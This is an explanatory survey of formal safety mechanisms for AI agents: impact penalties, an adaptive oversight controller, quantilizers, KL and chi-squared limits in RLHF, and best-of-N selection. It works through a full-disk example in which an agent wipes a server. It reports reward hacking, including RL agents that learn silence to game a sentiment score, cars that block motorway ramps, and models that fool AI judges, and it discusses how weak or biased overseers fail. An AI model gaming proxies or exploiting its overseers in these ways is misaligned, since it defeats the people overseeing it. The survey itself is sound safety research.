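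The post takes for granted an impact measure that is easy to specify and that gives catastrophes a high impact and reasonable plans a low one. The agent has a finite set of plans and chooses the one that maximises

u − I/R

where u is the plan's task value, I is its impact, and R is the amount of impact the agent will accept for one more unit of task value. R is therefore the inverse of the penalty weight λ. When R is close to 0, the agent chooses the best of the plans with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. When R is very large, the penalty hardly matters and the agent acts like a pure maximiser. The designer starts with a small R and raises it until the agent does something useful, and the question is how to avoid raising it too far.

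### When each plan becomes the best one

Suppose plan b has a higher task value than plan a and at least as much impact. The agent prefers b once

R > (I_b − I_a)/(u_b − u_a)

which is the extra impact divided by the extra task value. For the agent with the full disk, this gives three thresholds.

| Change of plan | Extra impact | Extra task value | R at which the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
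| From doing nothing to deleting temporary files | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| From temporary files to old backups | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| From old backups to wiping the server | 9 | 0.2 | 45 |

Deleting the backups would beat doing nothing once R reaches 3.75, but by then the agent has a better plan. TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four, or $11.25 an hour. Somebody who could mow the lawn instead would gain only $25 for three more hours of work, so the round is worth taking only if their time is worth less than about $8.33 an hour. TurnTrout proves that the next deal always looks worse once the agent has taken a good one. Because of these diminishing returns, R must be higher before the agent accepts a high-impact plan.

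A designer could instead make R a hard limit, as in a fixed impact budget. The agent would then delete temporary files once R reached 1 and wipe the server once R reached 12. Under the penalty, those thresholds are 1.67 and 45, which gives the designer more room for error. TurnTrout prefers the penalty partly because it tends to leave a wider margin before a catastrophe.

Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, thought a hard limit on impact was safer. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any ordinary penalty. TurnTrout replied that utility in the post lies between 0 and 1. This answers the objection as long as doing nothing has no impact, because the penalty then already acts as a hard limit at R. A plan with an impact above R would have a penalty of more than 1, so its total score would be negative and the agent would score higher by doing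 nothing.

### The four numbers

A real agent has far too many plans for anyone to list their thresholds. Finding when a particular plan becomes best doesn't help much either, because another plan may have almost the same task value, and the formula divides by the difference. If a computer stores values as 32-bit numbers, that difference could be as small as 10⁻⁷, making the upper bound on R ten million times the plan's impact.

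TurnTrout gets around this by considering a whole range of satisfactory plans. The designer supplies four numbers:

- I_cat, a lower bound on the impact of every catastrophic plan
- I_sat, an upper bound on the impact of the satisfactory plans, ignoring any plan that another one beats on task value without having more impact
- u_low and u_high, the lowest and highest task values in the satisfactory range

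With task values between 0 and 1, a satisfactory plan becomes the best one by the time R reaches

R_sat = I_sat/(u_high − u_low)

and no catastrophe can become the best plan before R reaches

R_cat = I_cat

At R_sat, the penalty for the best satisfactory plan is at most u_high − u_low. Its total score is therefore at least u_low, so no plan with a task value below u_low can beat it. When R is less than I_cat, the penalty for a catastrophe is more than 1. This is more than the agent could gain from the catastrophe, so doing nothing scores higher.

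The post calls the plans α-buffered if R_cat is at least 1 + α times R_sat. The required gap in impact is therefore

I_cat/I_sat ≥ (1 + α)/(u_high − u_low)

In the post's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of satisfactory plans, whose task values span a range of 0.3. These figures give an α of 2, so the designer could overshoot R_sat by a factor of three before a catastrophe became possible.

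A refined version compares the catastrophe with the worst satisfactory plan rather than with doing nothing. The condition becomes

I_cat/I_sat ≥ 1 + (1 + α)(1 − u_low)/(u_high − u_low)

If satisfactory plans have task values from 0.5 to 0.7 and the designer wants an α of 2.6, the simple condition requires catastrophes to have 18 times the impact of satisfactory plans, and the refined one requires 10 times. In the earlier example, with a u_low of 0.4, the safe factor rises from 3 to 4.5. (The post calls this "4.5-buffering", although by its own definition α is then 3.5.)

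Suppose the owner of the full disk would accept any plan with a task value of at least 0.3. The owner also knows that a task value of 0.6 is achievable with an impact of 1, and that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 12. Then R_sat is 3.33 and R_cat is 12, so α is 2.6. An agent with R set to 3.33 deletes the temporary files on its first run, so the owner doesn't need to experiment. The true threshold for wiping the server is 45, so the guarantee is cautious.

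The margin shrinks when the owner requires a higher task value. If only task values from 0.6 to 0.8 are satisfactory, I_sat is 3 and R_sat is 15, which is above R_cat, so the simple condition gives no guarantee. The refined condition still gives an α of 0.5. At an R of 15 the agent deletes the backups, which the theorem does not rule out because the owner did not classify that as a catastrophe.

The buffer is relative, so a designer can't use it to choose a starting R. TurnTrout warns against assuming that an R of 1 is safe, because that depends on the units of impact, and suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip. The size of the steps also matters, because a designer who multiplied R by 30 each time could go from 1.6, where the disk agent does nothing, straight to 48, where it wipes the server.

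### When the measure gives a catastrophe a low impact

The guarantee is only as reliable as the value used for I_cat. The next table changes the measured impact of wiping the server and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Measured impact of wiping the server | What the agent does as R rises |
|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing, then temporary files from 1.67, backups from 10, server from 45 |
| 2 | Nothing, then temporary files from 1.67, server from 2.5 |
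| 1.5 | Nothing, then server from 1.5 |
| 0 | Wipes the server at every R |

If the measured impact is 2, the owner who trusted the figure of 12 and set R to 3.33 loses the server on the first run. If it is 1.5, no value of R is both useful and safe, and raising R slowly doesn't help because the agent's first action is the catastrophe.

TurnTrout acknowledges that a designer's argument for the size of the gap will remain informal, but sees an improvement in the argument at least being about the right quantity. This seems correct, because people can examine and dispute a claim like "Catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of what we want", which is hard to do with a bare penalty weight. But the theorem doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true, and the post reports no experiments that test it for a particular measure. The claim may also be false for ambitious tasks even when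 the measure works well, since moving a company's entire storage to new machines could have nearly as much impact as destroying it.

### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

A designer who can't estimate the gap could set the penalty based on the agent's record. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a controller that makes the agent more cautious after each loss and less cautious otherwise. Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors.

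At each step, the agent has several candidate actions, one of which is a designated baseline action such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent gives each action a utility U. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other source of scores, also rates each action. The penalty Δ for an action adds up, over all the overseers, how far its rating differs from the rating of the baseline. The agent chooses the action that maximises

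U − λΔ

This is the attainable utility penalty with the overseers' ratings in place of the auxiliary values, and without the scale. After the action, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and changes the weight:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here η is the step size, and α is now the average loss the designer will tolerate. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one full loss, so the controller steers towards one full loss in every twenty steps.

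The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes loss, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. Under these assumptions, the penalty at some value λ̄ outweighs the largest possible gain in utility, so the agent always chooses the baseline. If the overseers use the impact column for the full disk as their penalty, λ̄ is 0.6, the inverse of 1.67, which is the R at which the agent begins to delete temporary files.

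Overman and Bayati get their bound by adding up all the changes in λ. With steps numbered from 0 to t, the average loss is exactly

α + (final λ − λ₀)/(η(t + 1))

where λ₀ is the starting weight. And λ can never exceed λ̄ + η, because above λ̄ the agent causes no loss and λ falls, while no single step can raise it by more than η. Putting this maximum into the formula gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

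provided λ₀ is no higher than λ̄ + η. If λ̄ is 0.6, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 0.05, the average loss is at most 12% after 100 steps and at most 5.7% after 1,000.

This upper bound on average harm holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary picks. Overman and Bayati also show that the temporary term can't be made much smaller in general. In their example, an agent has one harmful action that it prefers until λ reaches λ̄. With the numbers above, its first seven actions would all cause a full loss.

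The average loss can also settle at α even when the agent could easily have done better. Every harmless step lowers λ, so the controller keeps loosening the penalty until losses occur. A designer should therefore treat α as the average loss the agent will probably cause. The basic rule also lets λ fall below zero during a long harmless period, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. After 1,000 harmless steps, λ could fall from 0 to −5, and it might then take 59 full losses in a row to bring it back above 0.6. A floor at zero would cut this to seven and leave the bound intact.

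### Weak overseers, late reports and harmful baselines

A low rating for a catastrophe is a problem here too, although the controller can partly compensate by raising λ. Overman and Bayati show that if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action gains more than B in utility over the baseline, the agent is safe once λ reaches B/κ. Suppose B is 1, and the overseers barely distinguish one harmful action from the baseline, so that κ is 0.01. The λ needed for safety could then be as high as 100. If λ starts from 0 and the step size is the same, the bound would take about 20,000 steps to fall to 10%. If κ is 0, there is no guarantee.

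The controller also needs timely and accurate reports of losses. If reports arrive up to D steps late, the bound rises by D/(t + 1). A delay of 20 steps would raise the earlier figures from 12% to 32% after 100 steps, and from 5.7% to 7.7% after 1,000. Random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks over time. Consistent bias is more serious, because a judge who always understates the loss by 0.1 can permanently add ten percentage points to the bound.

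The assumption that the baseline is harmless is probably the most demanding one. It fails for a car on a motorway, which crashes if the agent stops steering. If the baseline action causes an average loss above α, then λ keeps rising, the agent keeps choosing the baseline, and the losses continue.

### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled the ethical violations in each scene, such as deception or theft. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose from about five actions at each step, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each covering a different ethical concern. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

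| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The results are close to the targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to the short runs, an explanation consistent with the bound. They also say that oversight did not substantially reduce reward. That holds for the 15% target, but at the 5% target the agent earned about 27% less than the agent with no penalty and only slightly more than one that always took the baseline action.

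The game has no do-nothing action, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, as counted by separate calls to Sonnet. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, which made the baseline harmless by definition, even in scenes where every option was bad. The losses used to adjust λ also came from Sonnet's counts, so an agent with access to those counts could have avoided every excess violation directly. The experiment is good evidence that the controller reaches its target when it has reliable reports of loss, but it shows much less about whether weak overseers can recognise harm by themselves.

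In a separate experiment with a coding agent, the rate of harmful code also stayed near the target. An appendix compares the method with attainable utility preservation in a gridworld whose conditions change over time, where a fixed λ cannot adapt.

### Rare catastrophes

Overman and Bayati concede that a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions for these. The full-disk example suggests that this limitation is serious. Suppose the agent does the same job on one machine after another, with the harm column as the loss, λ starting at 0, and η and α as before. There is no penalty on the first job, so the agent wipes the server. λ then rises to 0.095 and stays close to 0.1, where the agent alternates between deleting backups and deleting temporary files. The average loss after 100 jobs is about 6%, so the agent stays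 well within the 12% bound despite having wiped the first server.

The designer can start λ at 0.7 instead, which keeps the average loss at or below 5% from the beginning. The agent does nothing at first, then deletes temporary files, and after about 120 jobs begins to delete backups. Those small losses keep λ high enough to protect the server. But this works only because a minor harm happens to come before the major one. If deleting backups were not an option, λ would keep falling, and the agent would wipe a server on job 134 and on every twentieth job after that, without the average loss ever exceeding 5%.

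Lowering the target α doesn't solve the problem. The bound on the average loss also bounds the total, and when λ starts at 0, it allows seven full losses beyond what α permits, even if α is 0. Starting λ at 0.7 with α at 0 rules out those seven losses, but then λ never falls, so the agent only ever takes the baseline action.

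## Staying close to a trusted policy: quantilizers and divergence limits

A designer who has no reliable impact measure and can't risk learning from losses can still observe how careful people do a job. An agent that copies them causes about as much harm as they do but does the job no better. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of those careful people. The quantilizer ranks the possible actions by task value and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in the proportions in which the trusted policy would choose them. With q at 1 it imitates the trusted policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions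 the trusted policy might take.

In the full-disk example, the trusted policy is that of a careful human, who wipes the server with probability 0.001, deletes backups with probability 0.099 and deletes temporary files with probability 0.4. These three plans make up exactly the top half of the human's distribution, so a quantilizer with q at 0.5 doubles their probabilities and never chooses to do nothing.

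| q | Chance of wiping the server | Average task value | Expected harm | Trusted harm divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.64 | 0.0218 | 0.0218 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 10.9 |

### The bound and its proof

The last column is an upper bound on expected harm. Let p(a) be the trusted policy's probability of action a, P(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) the harm, which is never negative. The quantilizer either drops an action or divides its probability by q (for an action on the borderline, it does something in between). So P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action, and multiplying by the harm and adding up gives

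Σₐ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ p(a)c(a)

The proof doesn't depend on what c is, so it covers every harm function, including the one nobody has managed to write down. The designer needs only an estimate of how much harm the trusted policy causes on average. In the table, the bound is exact at 0.5 and 0.1 because both harmful plans lie entirely within the top fraction. At 0.01, the quantilizer excludes most of the probability that the trusted policy gives to deleting backups, so the true harm is well below the bound.

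Taylor also proved that no agent with the same guarantee can do better. Suppose an agent's expected harm must be at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, whatever the harm function. The agent can't give any action a probability above p(a)/q, because all the harm might lie in that one action. Within those limits, it gets the highest expected value by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on, which is what a quantilizer does. A quantilizer is optimal only if the designer knows nothing about where the harm lies. A designer who knew the harm column would have the agent delete old backups every time, so it would never wipe the server.

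Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that a penalty for unusual actions doesn't give this guarantee if the agent takes the single action with the best score after the penalty. Such an agent puts all its probability on one action, which the trusted policy may almost never take. With a continuous range of actions, the hidden loss has no limit.

### When the trusted policy is a poor guide

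Dividing by q magnifies the trusted policy's expected harm in the bound. If the careful human caused an expected harm of 0.2, a q of 0.1 would give a bound of 2, which rules nothing out on a scale that ends at 1. A quantilizer is also limited by what the trusted policy can do, because it never takes an action that the trusted policy would never take. If only one human plan in a million solves a problem, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will solve it, on average, at most once in 100,000 attempts.

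*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. The table shows how this could happen. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.02 to the average task value but makes the loss of the server ten times as likely, and a designer who saw only the task values would have no warning of this.

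The guarantee also depends on the assumption that harm is never negative. Carey finds that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the trusted policy still has a guarantee. Suppose the trusted policy includes two rare plans, each with probability 0.01. One has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other a hidden harm of 1,000, so they cancel out. If only the harmful plan ranks in the top half, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 chooses it 2% of the time and never chooses the beneficial one, for an average loss of 20. The bound on the harmful effects still holds, but the quantilizer no longer gets the benefits that made the trusted policy acceptable.

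MIRI hoped that quantilizers would avoid building maximisers to do their work, since that would be a bizarre action under the trusted policy. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. The bound applies here too, so with q at 0.1, a quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as careful people to hand a job to an unrestricted optimiser. If they do so once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, but if they do so once in twenty, it could do so half the time.

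### Many choices in a row

The factor 1/q applies to each choice separately, so it compounds over several choices. Suppose three machines hold copies of the same backup, and real harm occurs only if all three copies are deleted. A careful human who treats each machine as a separate job deletes each copy with probability 0.099, and all three with probability of about one in a thousand. An agent that quantilizes each job with q at 0.1 deletes each copy with probability 0.99, and all three with probability 0.97. The risk grows by a factor of 10 for each choice and 1,000 for all three together.

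Harm that adds up is less of a problem. Over a hundred unrelated jobs, the human wipes 0.1 servers on average and the agent wipes one, so the factor is still ten. But it can be hard to tell whether harm adds up. In one of Taylor's examples, an agent buys or sells one share each minute, and another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. Each choice is ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million choices would start a dangerous AI.

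A designer can restore the bound by quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps. The expected harm of the whole plan is then at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy, however the harm arises. But the agent has much less room to improve. With q at 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of complete human plans. For a long project, these may be only slightly better than an average plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats an intermediate case, in which the unknown harm is a penalty on the reward in a Markov decision process. The best policy then needs only the current state and perhaps the time as input. This approach covers the share-trading agent only if the model's states include the recorded choices.

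### The KL limit in language-model training

Developers of language models use a different way to stay close to a trusted policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward, and a model that maximises it alone may exploit its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the expected score minus

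β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference policy, often the same model after it has learned from example answers. KL divergence measures how much π differs from the reference:

KL(P ‖ p) = Σₐ P(a) · log(P(a)/p(a))

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. In practice, the trainer applies the penalty to each token (roughly a word), using the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token.

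For a single choice with task value v, the best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each plan's trusted probability by an exponential of its value:

P(a) = p(a) · exp(λ · v(a)) / Z, with λ = 1/β

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy P_λ. The objective for any policy P works out as β · (log Z − KL(P ‖ P_λ)). Since KL divergence is never negative, and is 0 only when the two policies are identical, P_λ is the best choice. Here a larger λ makes the agent bolder, whereas in the impact penalties it made the agent more cautious.

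| λ | Chance of wiping the server | Average task value | Expected harm | KL from the careful human, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.86 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.86 |

The careful human is 99 times as likely to delete backups as to wipe the server. Wiping the server has a task value 0.2 higher, so at λ = 50 its odds relative to deleting backups rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the human's caution hardly matters. At λ = 10, the expected harm is about the same as for the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the task value is 0.74 instead of 0.80.

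### What a KL limit permits in rare cases

A limit on KL divergence can allow a large increase in the probability of a rare harm. Suppose the trusted policy causes some disaster once in a million times. A policy that causes it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves the same, has a KL divergence of

0.1 · log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats

This is less than the agent with the full disk uses at λ = 10. If the trusted policy caused the disaster only once in a trillion times, raising the probability to 10% would still take a divergence of just 2.44 nats, because the divergence grows only logarithmically as the disaster gets rarer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause the one-in-a-million disaster at most once in 100,000 times.

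Chi-squared divergence (χ²) penalises large ratios more heavily. It is the average of (P(a)/p(a) − 1)² under the trusted policy. An inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) implies that the new probability of any event E is at most √((1 + χ²) · p(E)), where p(E) is its probability under the trusted policy. The next table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

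| What the designer limits | Limit | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.30 nats | about 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | about 0.3% |
| Largest ratio P(a)/p(a) | 10 | 0.001% |

A KL limit does guarantee that an action with a trusted probability of exactly 0 stays impossible, because any increase would make the divergence infinite. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, doesn't guarantee even this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the agent's reward gain probability. With a limit of 0.1, the agent with the full disk would move about ten percentage points of probability to wiping the server.

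### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

The reference policy in a language model is a prediction of what people would write, and a careful predictor doesn't rule something out just because it has never seen it. Cohen and colleagues show why this undermines the KL limit. Suppose a person would never wipe a server, but an imitator gives that action a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is tiny, so by that measure the imitator is excellent. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has an infinite divergence from the person, even though it uses none of its KL budget.

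Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximises the agent's reward. If the variant's program is 100 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's, and past data can't lower that ratio because both fit the data equally well. After the event, an agent can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking while adding only about 100 bits, or 69 nats, to its total divergence from the imitator, however long it goes on acting. The size of this divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, regardless of how safe the human demonstrators were.

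More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. The team trained four agents with the 10-nat budget, discarding one that had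 learned poorly, and three with the 20-nat budget.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. Switching to silence used much of the divergence budget, but staying silent used little, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations as better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7% with the 20-nat agents. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

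A KL limit of 10 nats lets an agent make an event certain if its original probability was one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student, so the agent had probably diverged more from real people than from the model of people. That frequency is an estimate, as they didn't search the training data. Silence is also a mild failure, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment supports the claim that simple, inhuman behaviour requires little KL divergence, but it doesn't test the more alarming part of the theorem.

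Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses put the chance of wiping the server at 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is among the credible ones, any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. The remedy also corrects only the imitator's errors, not the person's. If the real person causes a disaster once in a million times, a policy within 1.06 nats of that person can still cause one 10% of the time.

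### When the reward has extreme errors

Even with a perfect reference policy and a KL limit, a higher proxy reward may not lead to better results. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Whether a higher U brings a higher V depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

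If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy achieves any chosen average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy can raise the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which adds at least about 10 to the average with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. It can instead raise the chance of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, which also adds at least about 10 but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The agent behaves normally almost all the time, and true utility stays close to that of the reference policy. The "catastrophe" in the paper's title is that all the apparent improvement is error, not that the agent does great damage.

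Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. The average proxy reward then has an upper bound for any given KL divergence. If true utility is also light-tailed, has no maximum and is independent of the error, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it.

They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, while 30,000 random strings gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The failure the theorem describes therefore probably doesn't occur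 in these models, although the search could have missed an extreme score.

A designer can also prevent this failure by capping the reward, but a cap doesn't limit the harm a high-scoring plan can do. The agent with the full disk has task values between 0 and 1, and it still wipes the server at λ = 50.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with measures from a related family, the Rényi divergences, that give more weight to large probability ratios. A fixed limit on such a divergence means the average reward can no longer grow without bound, provided the reward's tails are heavy but not too heavy.

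### A floor under the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on what people actually want. They assume that the proxy has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward under the trusted policy. They also compare policies by how often each one visits every combination of state and action, which they call the occupancy measure. If G is a policy's gain in true reward over the trusted policy, and G′ is its gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

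G ≥ (1/r) · (G′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The policy gets credit for its proxy gain and loses some of it for every departure from familiar situations. With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, true reward may fall by as much as 0.375.

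Suppose the true reward for the agent with the full disk is task value minus harm. True reward and task value then have a correlation of 0.99, even though wiping the server is a disaster, because the careful human almost never wipes it. The human's average true reward is 0.31.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 1 | at least 0.58 | 0.62 |
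| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 9 | at least 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Always wipe the server | 999 | at least −0.31 | 0 |

The floor is useful for both quantilizers and correctly gives no assurance about the maximiser. But calculating it requires the correlation, which nobody can compute exactly without knowing the true reward. A designer might estimate the correlation by asking people to judge a sample of the careful human's work. A sample of 500 jobs has a 61% chance of including no server wipes. If wiping a server were a thousand times more harmful, the true correlation would be slightly negative and the theorem would not apply, but the sample would probably look just as reassuring.

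The occupancy measure matters because small changes in behaviour can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one looked similar at each step but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on the action probabilities alone, in almost any form, can't guarantee a floor. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer but differ when an agent acts over many steps.

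The experiments covered five settings. In the traffic setting, the proxy was average speed, and the unrestricted agent used self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Trusted policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
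|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both limits prevented the collapse that occurred with no limit. The chi-squared limit on occupancy did clearly better in the glucose and tomato settings, but the chatbot results are too close to show which limit did better. Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer couldn't observe true reward outside a simulation. The method also estimates the divergence with a neural network, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the trained agents. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since presented a robust-optimisation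 version based on the same definition.

### Training without the penalty, and choosing the best of many answers

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the reward has fewer errors for a model to exploit. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to 0 in this setting and cites other recent work that does the same. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the penalty made relatively little difference to a small model's performance on reasoning problems. Neither paper shows that the penalty is unnecessary for safety, since scores on reasoning problems don't measure harm. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward. It reports better results than with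 a KL penalty, including fewer cases of a model fooling an AI judge.

GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-N sampling, a common technique, has nearly the same guarantee. The system draws N answers from the trusted policy and returns the one with the highest score. Because it can only return an answer it drew, each answer is at most N times as likely as under the trusted policy, so expected harm is at most N times as high.

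A larger N weakens the bound and makes the selection more prone to errors in the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold", beyond which further selection lowers true reward, and proposes ways to find it and stop there. The paper also lists cases with no threshold, where true reward keeps rising with more selection or falls from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the same selection rule but lowers the scores of answers the system is uncertain about.

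*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores as N grew. With N at 75, spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised the rate of safe task completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points over the original policy's 43.8%. The bound on best-of-N gives no guarantee for these robots, because the original policy violated safety constraints 10.3% of the time and 75 times that is far above 100%.

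## How much a designer must specify to make a capable agent safe

A designer with a trusted policy doesn't have to describe what people want. The alternative is to describe it so well that an agent can pursue the description without restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information that description must contain. If the designer supplies too little, the agent is certain to do badly on average. The quantilizer's bound, by contrast, is an upper limit on harm.

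### A world that is safe until somebody optimises it

In the model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens. For an agent that maintains a company's software, it would include every future prompt, data file and test log. A true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't know r*, so the designer gives it a proxy reward r̂, written by hand or learned from people's choices. The agent then learns exactly how the world responds to every policy and adopts the one with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how it came about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist, in contrast to objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person.

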